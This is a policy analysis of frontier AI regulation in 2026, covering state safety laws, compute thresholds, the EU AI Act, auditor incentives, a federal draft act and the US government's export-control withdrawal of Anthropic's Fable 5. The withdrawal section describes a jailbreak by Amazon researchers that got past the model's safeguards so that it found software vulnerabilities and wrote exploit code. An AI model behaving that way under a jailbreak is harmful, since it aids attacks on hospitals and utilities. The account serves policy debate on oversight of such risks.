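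New York's law still improved on California's in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, including further reporting requirements. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as a federal department could.

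New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The requirement works more like a register than a licence, since neither state lets officials reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. In New York, a developer that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model.

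The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026, likewise sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say the act's main novelty is a yearly independent audit, which no other state requires. An earlier print of the bill set the same maximum penalties as New York's act and ruled out private lawsuits for violations. New York's act also rules them out, so a hospital in either state could not use these acts to sue a developer that had broken its own framework.

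Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Few developers could realistically avoid all three, and a framework published for one state can be read anywhere.

### Whether 10^26 operations is the right threshold

All three states use computing power to decide which models their laws cover. This measure is practical because developers can estimate before training whether the law will apply, and because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. But evidence from Anthropic suggests that the threshold is already too high.

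On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". The figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts, so it can fairly be compared with SB 53's threshold. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

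This does not exempt Anthropic itself, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold. The commenter Vladimir Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. But most of the duties apply model by model. If a Claude model used 8 × 10^25 operations, California would not require Anthropic to publish a risk summary for it or report a critical safety incident involving it, even if it outperformed a model above the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports for its smaller models anyway, as a form of self-regulation.

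SB 53's whistleblower rules are broader. They protect a frontier developer's safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of the developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much computing power the model took to train.

The gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. If a model needed C operations and better methods make training m times as efficient, an equally capable model needs only

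C / m

operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that methods available since then are about three times as efficient. An equally capable model would then need 10^26, and the acts cover only models trained with more than that. Any further improvement would take it clearly below the threshold. These are one commenter's guesses, and few people could check them, because developers usually keep their training figures secret. That is a weakness of the threshold in itself, since an attorney general cannot easily tell which models the law covers.

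Distillation is another way to avoid the computing-power threshold, because SB 53 has no clear rule for counting the computing power used to train the larger model that a distilled model learned from. New York's original act defined "knowledge distillation", but the amended act does not mention it.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has been proposing since June to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. He said that relying on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, and that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently.

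Lowering the threshold would also cover many models that pose little danger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Growing training budgets are therefore a reason to raise the threshold, even though growing efficiency is a reason to lower it.

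Other measurements taken during training can also mislead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, first.

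A low compute threshold would work better for deciding which developers must test their models than for deciding which models are dangerous. The tests could then determine which safeguards a model needs. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend that the Legislature change it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also uses a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based for example on its capabilities or number of users, so an unusually efficient model could still be covered.

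Systemic risks are those that arise from the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market or cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act has no equivalent of SB 53's condition about human oversight, so the risk of a model helping a ransomware gang attack hospitals could qualify even if the gang directed every step.

Wherever they are based, providers of these models have four main duties: to test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission; and to protect the models against theft and attack.

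A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out more specific steps for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter requires signatories to consider four risks for every such model, including help with cyberattacks. Each company writes a framework, defines risk levels, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and normally gives the AI Office a report by the time the model reaches the market. If a model may have contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company should send a first report within two days.

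Under the Act, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. In the earlier example of a delay that costs a developer $300 million, a fine of that size would deter a breach if the chance of incurring it were above 20%.

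In April, Just Security wrote that no regulator had the authority to make Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview. The European Commission now has that authority in the EU. But it has no waiting period in which to examine a model before release, and by the time it has tested one and heard the provider's side, attackers may already have built exploits. Its order would also cover only the EU market, so someone in Texas could still use the model to find a flaw in software that a hospital in Lyon runs.

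It is harder to tell how the Commission has used its powers. It has received OpenAI's report on the German wiki, but that doesn't show that it has ordered any change. Customers would notice a forced withdrawal of a leading model, and the companies or Washington initiated the known withdrawals and delays of 2026. Four months is a short time for an authority that must first gather documents and run tests, so the lack of a visible order is weak evidence about its willingness to issue one.

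In April, Just Security criticized the Act because enforcement had not begun, which is out of date, and, more importantly, because neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far companies must reduce a risk, by what means, or how to measure the reduction. Suppose two developers have models that can build browser exploits, and in testing one developer blocks 99% of attackers' requests while the other blocks 90%. Both have reduced the risk. The Act contains no figure that either has failed to meet, and under the Code each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

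A fixed figure would also have problems, because a filter that blocks 99% of one tester's requests may block far fewer of another's, and developers would concentrate on passing the official test. Courts have long applied open standards such as "reasonable care", which become clearer as decisions accumulate. The Commission can also do its own evaluation and reject a company's judgement, which officials in California cannot do. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reduces catastrophic risk and to follow that description, but not to bring the risk below any particular level.

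The criticism still matters in practice, because until the Commission has decided some cases and published its reasons, developers cannot know what will satisfy it and utilities cannot know what protection to expect.

### What auditors check, and who pays them

A legal duty to follow a framework does little if outsiders cannot find out whether the company followed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes this objection to California's approach, arguing that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The California Assembly's *SB 53*, an analysis of an earlier draft, describes a requirement for yearly outside audits that the final act left out. The audits would have started in 2030, giving the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

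Illinois kept the idea of independent audits, and from 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, release reports and truthful statements. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted documents, although the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The audit report must describe any material breaches and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

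These audits test whether a company kept its promises. An auditor could find that a developer had fully complied with a weak framework, and would have no duty to judge whether a particular model was safe to release. Because the audits are yearly, they might also examine a release after a newer model had replaced it. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November.

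The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the next year. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, restrained only by the uncertain threat of a lawsuit.

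Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years, for $10 million in total. If a critical report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to drop the auditor, writing it costs the auditor $4 million on average. If a lenient report carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs $50 million, writing it costs $1 million on average. The auditor is then $3 million better off being lenient, even though its fee doesn't depend on the result.

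Bullock offers an argument without data, but there is good evidence from another field. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It is also easier to recheck a pollution reading than a judgment about the quality of a company's risk assessment.

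The outside audits promised in the White House accord have the same weakness. Illinois could reduce the problem by assigning auditors or paying them from a common fund, but its act does neither.

### The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

A federal proposal would give auditors something to lose. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before it is formally introduced as a bill. It was still a discussion draft when Bullock assessed it in July 2026, and Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October.

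The draft would give CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, a basis in statute, authorise $100 million a year for it and make it a regulator. CAISI would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It would write rules on conflicts of interest, how auditors are funded and what an audit must include. The auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, a much wider task than checking whether the developer had followed its own framework.

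A licence gives the auditor in the example a financial reason to report honestly. If it has five similar clients, losing its licence would cost it $50 million in future profits. A 10% chance that CAISI detects a lenient report and revokes the licence adds $5 million to the average cost of leniency. The total is then $6 million, compared with $4 million for an honest report. This depends on CAISI rechecking enough audits to make a 10% chance of detection realistic.

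Through rulemaking, the Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by writing a few general paragraphs. The department could update the requirements without waiting for Congress, which would partly answer the objection that legislation is too slow for AI. Bullock acknowledges that this assumes the department is willing to make such rules, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

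The draft is weakest when an auditor finds a problem. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock finds no clear penalty for a developer that cooperates fully and then ignores the findings. CAISI might try to create one through its rules, but courts have recently been wary of agencies that read broad powers into general wording, so he wants Congress to write the penalty into the act. The draft also protects employees only when they report a violation of federal law, so an engineer who warned the government about a lawful but very dangerous model could still lose her job.

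The main dispute is over the federal draft's proposed three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. Unlike an executive order, an act of Congress can displace a state statute.

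Some commentators think the draft would displace only the California, New York and Illinois laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock would accept that, because the federal rules would be stronger than the state laws they replaced. But he expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not just its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, the draft might override state laws on matters such as child safety if companies could obey them only by training their models differently.

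The draft's definition of "development" matters even more for release decisions because it includes "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether a model meets the safety or capability thresholds for release. For three years, a state probably could not enact the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases that New York abandoned, and the draft gives no federal authority a clear power to block such a release either.

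Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but he thinks passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He would narrow its override of state laws and strengthen the enforcement. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes a broad override. Obernolte had long wanted one and found a Democratic partner only by accepting the federal safety rules, so the draft could lose the support that made it bipartisan if the override were narrowed.

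## Government control without a statute in the United States

No American statute lets officials block the release of an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless used an export-control letter to force Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch, and OpenAI restricted the launch of another model at the White House's request.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the federal body with the most experience testing commercial models, had little influence on either decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have had voluntary testing agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Developers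 often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can measure the models' full capabilities.

CAISI has good access, but it cannot delay or restrict a model, whatever it finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's advice. CAISI has about $15 million this year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job.

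In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Republican senator Ted Budd urged two White House officials to let it publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). For now, a utility learns of CAISI's assessment of a model only if the developer chooses to share it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It sets out four steps for dealing with models that are unusually good at attacking software:

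1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
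4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

A developer may decline to take part. The order also states that nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, whereas many press reports described them as a review before public release. It adds that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. The government's month could shorten defenders' head start, which would leave systems exposed for longer unless officials used the time to find and fix flaws themselves.

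The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury. It is supposed to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. This part of the order is the most likely to speed up repairs. If three companies' models scan the same library, one confirmed report would help its maintainers much more than three unchecked ones.

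But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically include money for the clearinghouse, and warned that collecting such sensitive data in one place could attract attackers. The NSA's advisory role is also awkward, because the agency spies on foreign targets through flaws in their software and may prefer to leave some unpatched.

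Another provision calls for CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing had largely left out organisations like these in April. The order provides no new money for this either.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power. Anthropic's statements and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describe most of what happened.

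| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's export-control letter |
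| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies also called officials. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

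The Commerce letter barred foreign nationals from using the models without a licence, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department threatened Anthropic with criminal charges if it disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The letter still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

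David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon usable. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that a White House official told Politico the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. They have not published evidence of this, and Anthropic said they never raised it with the company.

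Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the flaws it had seen Fable 5 find as minor and already known. It argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent jailbreaks completely.

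Anthropic later tested its claim that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, including its small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability shown in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

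Security leaders sided with Anthropic in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media published *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that the jailbreak allowed only code review that defenders do every day, and that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer also opposed the export order, but criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had previously called a threat.

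The government's case does not depend entirely on what Amazon's researchers obtained. Only Fable 5's filters kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, the strongest attack tool then available. If the filters failed on a harmless request, they might also fail on a dangerous one. That possibility was a good reason to test the filters urgently, but a weaker reason to shut everything down, because testers had already spent thousands of hours looking for a jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of attacks and had found none. It also hardly explains why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to get past.

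### The terms of restoration

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had led to the order, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its view, so Anthropic's summary is the only account available.

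The decision to lift the controls reflected pressure within the administration as well as the quality of the filters. Transformer describes a struggle for influence in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to the company, which had agreed to detect and fix security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards.

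Officials used a dispute over one jailbreak to obtain promises about models that did not yet exist. The promises concern security and seem reasonable. But Loesel of the James Madison Institute fears this kind of leverage, and officials could use it to ask for something else next time.

The withdrawal took the models away from people it was meant to protect. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in his country had been using it. Partners who had just received Mythos 5 for defensive work lost it for at least two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for many of them, in the United States and abroad.

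### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. OpenAI complied the next day.

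Accounts differ on who chose the partners. Axios' source called them "government-approved", while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who they were. Officials may therefore have been able to veto a partner, or they may only have received a list. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and opposed making it the long-term default, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch by 8 July, after a delay of about 12 days. It has not publicly explained what it learned during the delay or why the model had become safe to release.

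Meanwhile, officials were writing the voluntary framework that the June order called for. On 4 August they briefed a handful of companies and told them the government would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents from sources briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, though The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering adding them. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but outsiders still did not know the thresholds or the names of the trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

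Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the exact questions on a cyber benchmark could train its model to do badly on them, and publishing a good set of attack exercises could help real attackers. That doesn't justify hiding who has to be tested, how long a review can take, or how a water company could apply to become a trusted partner.

Several people have tried to get the framework's text released. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September, the legal group Protect Democracy sued several agencies for records (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

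### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licence is permission that the law requires before someone may act, with a penalty for acting without it. OpenAI did not need a licence to launch GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused a request. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route.

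Critics on the left and right agree that the arrangement is not voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the June order as an involuntary approval system in practice.

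The Center for American Progress also sees a stark contradiction between the export controls and the June order's clause on licensing. I think the contradiction is more political than legal. The clause means only that one section of the order does not authorise licensing. Another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, so Commerce could impose a licence requirement under export law without breaking the order. Companies that had relied on the word "voluntary" still had good reason to feel misled.

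The description "licensing in practice" fits American developers of closed models with cyber skills like those of Mythos. It fits other developers less well, and two cases in one month are a small sample. OpenAI told the administration in August that it was slowing Astra, but an official described the slowdown as voluntary. A formal licensing system would also normally have a legal basis, published criteria, equal treatment, a record of evidence and a right of appeal.

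The legal basis for the export controls is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals of every country. American law does treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

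Commerce could argue that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access may amount to a slow release of the technology. It could also argue that some answers might count as controlled technology, such as those that explain how to build tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that remote use is an export. He notes that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already. The government's position is strongest for the weights, which ordinary users never receive.

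A court seems unlikely to settle this soon. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with little to decide. The request to OpenAI did not raise the same question, because the government did not claim that OpenAI had to comply.

The government has published almost no criteria. The benchmark is classified, the framework is secret, and Commerce privately agreed on the terms for restoring Fable 5. Theresa Payton, a White House technology chief under George W. Bush, told the Daily Signal that nobody has a clear understanding of what will put a model "in the penalty box". Developers who have not seen the standard cannot adjust their safeguards to meet it, and hospitals cannot tell whether a model that passed is safe enough to depend on.

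It is harder to judge whether the government treated the companies equally. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times about the planned launch of Fable 5 and that the government did not object. OpenAI got its request before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using. GPT-5.5 remained on sale even though it could find the same flaws. An official explained that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That would justify treating Fable 5 differently if its safeguards had really failed.

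The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right, though Sacks denied any link. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and the White House asked OpenAI for similar caution, so punishment was probably not the only motive. Without criteria that apply to everyone, outsiders cannot tell how large a part it played.

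Smaller developers have a different complaint. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Just Security suggests that the leading developers may even welcome the secrecy because they help design a system that could keep competitors out.

The evidence is also not public. Kessler said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its findings had little influence. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce to share its technical evaluations and to say whether it had held other models to the same standard (Representative Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier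 Model Export Controls*, 2026). Officials may have had secret intelligence that would make their decision look better, but they could have shown it to Congress in a classified briefing, which the members offered to accept.

Appeal is the weakest part of the system. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Anthropic could have applied for an export licence or sued, but the export statute exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Kessler said that other departments do not need to review a letter of this kind, as they do a licence application. In practice, Anthropic appealed by sending engineers to Washington and talking to people close to the president. A foreign hospital had no one to contact, and a startup with twenty employees would find this kind of appeal much harder than Anthropic did.

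### What the government was able to stop

In June, the Commerce Department took a leading model away from users worldwide less than five hours after Anthropic received the department's letter. Just Security had argued in April that no regulator could have made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview, but the June withdrawal shows that this underestimated what the federal government could do once it was willing to stretch an existing law.

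The order's success depended on circumstances that may not recur. Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled or rented, obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it, and could not tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that checked nationality could obey the same order and keep serving users it identified as American, including criminals and anyone using a stolen American identity. The order also came three days after release, too late to undo any misuse in that time.

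Export controls also do not ensure that the government learns of a danger in time. The government acted on the jailbreak because Amazon reported it. After the withdrawal, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. Companies that expect a shutdown within hours of reporting a weakness have a reason to report fewer, and officials would then know less about the next model before its public release.

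## What a public power to delay a release would need

A pause power is legal authority for a public body to delay, restrict or reverse a model's release. In June the Commerce Department did much the same under export law, which Congress had written for other purposes. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that a formal review would not give officials a new veto over models, because they already have one. A statute could limit that veto. It would have to settle which models the power covers, who tests them, what finding justifies a delay, how long the delay lasts, who hears an appeal, and who may use the model for defence during the delay.

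### Nine proposals and their authors

Four of the nine main proposals from 2026 come from companies that would have to obey them, or from those companies' leaders. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, and Amodei added five principles for legislation on 30 November. On 1 July, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* two weeks later. The other five proposals come from Just Security, the Atlantic Council, Third Way and members of Congress, who introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July.

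| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Main power | Would it regulate its author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security | April | A regulator tests a model before broad release and can pause it | No |
| Anthropic | June | An agency can fine a developer, bar its next models or restrict existing ones | Yes |
| Altman | 1 July | An international forum sets standards and certifies those who meet them | Yes |
| Hassabis | 14 July | An industry-funded body tests models, at first by agreement | Yes |
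| Atlantic Council | July | Officials may restrict a model only under public criteria and with a written finding | No |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | The commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | The homeland security secretary can order a shutdown after an incident | No |
| Sexton, for Third Way | 20 August | Every frontier model must pass a review before release | No |
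| Amodei | 30 November | Testing is compulsory, and officials can block training or deployment | Yes |

OpenAI has been the most reluctant of the three companies to let officials block a model. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that in June Altman asked Congress to spend more on testing but not to require approval before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's legislative blueprint cannot stop a deployment. Altman's forum would have some leverage, because countries and companies that broke its rules could lose access to frontier models and markets.

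A regulator that companies help to design may come to serve them instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while startups do not. Hassabis's plan is the most exposed to capture because the industry would fund the body that tests it. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the plan, but its details matter more than their endorsements, since rivals may agree on a rule because it is sensible or because it burdens them little.

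Neither bill is close to becoming law. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects them to be keener on regulation than the White House is. Some want more than a power to pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

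### Which models the power covers

Anthropic's framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act applies from 10^26 operations, the level California uses. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that would take over $100 million of computing power, at cloud prices, to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. Third Way and Just Security would base coverage on computing power and capability, but neither gives a number.

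None of the three definitions would cover a hypothetical startup that earns $20 million a year, spends $300 million, and trains an unusually efficient model with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if that model could attack a hospital network as well as Mythos Preview could.

Officials would find this gap hard to close under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could raise the thresholds by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary mentions no authority to lower them, although Anthropic warns that dangerous models may take less computing power to train over time. Anthropic's own proposal would have an agency review its thresholds every year, and Anthropic may later add a threshold based on capability.

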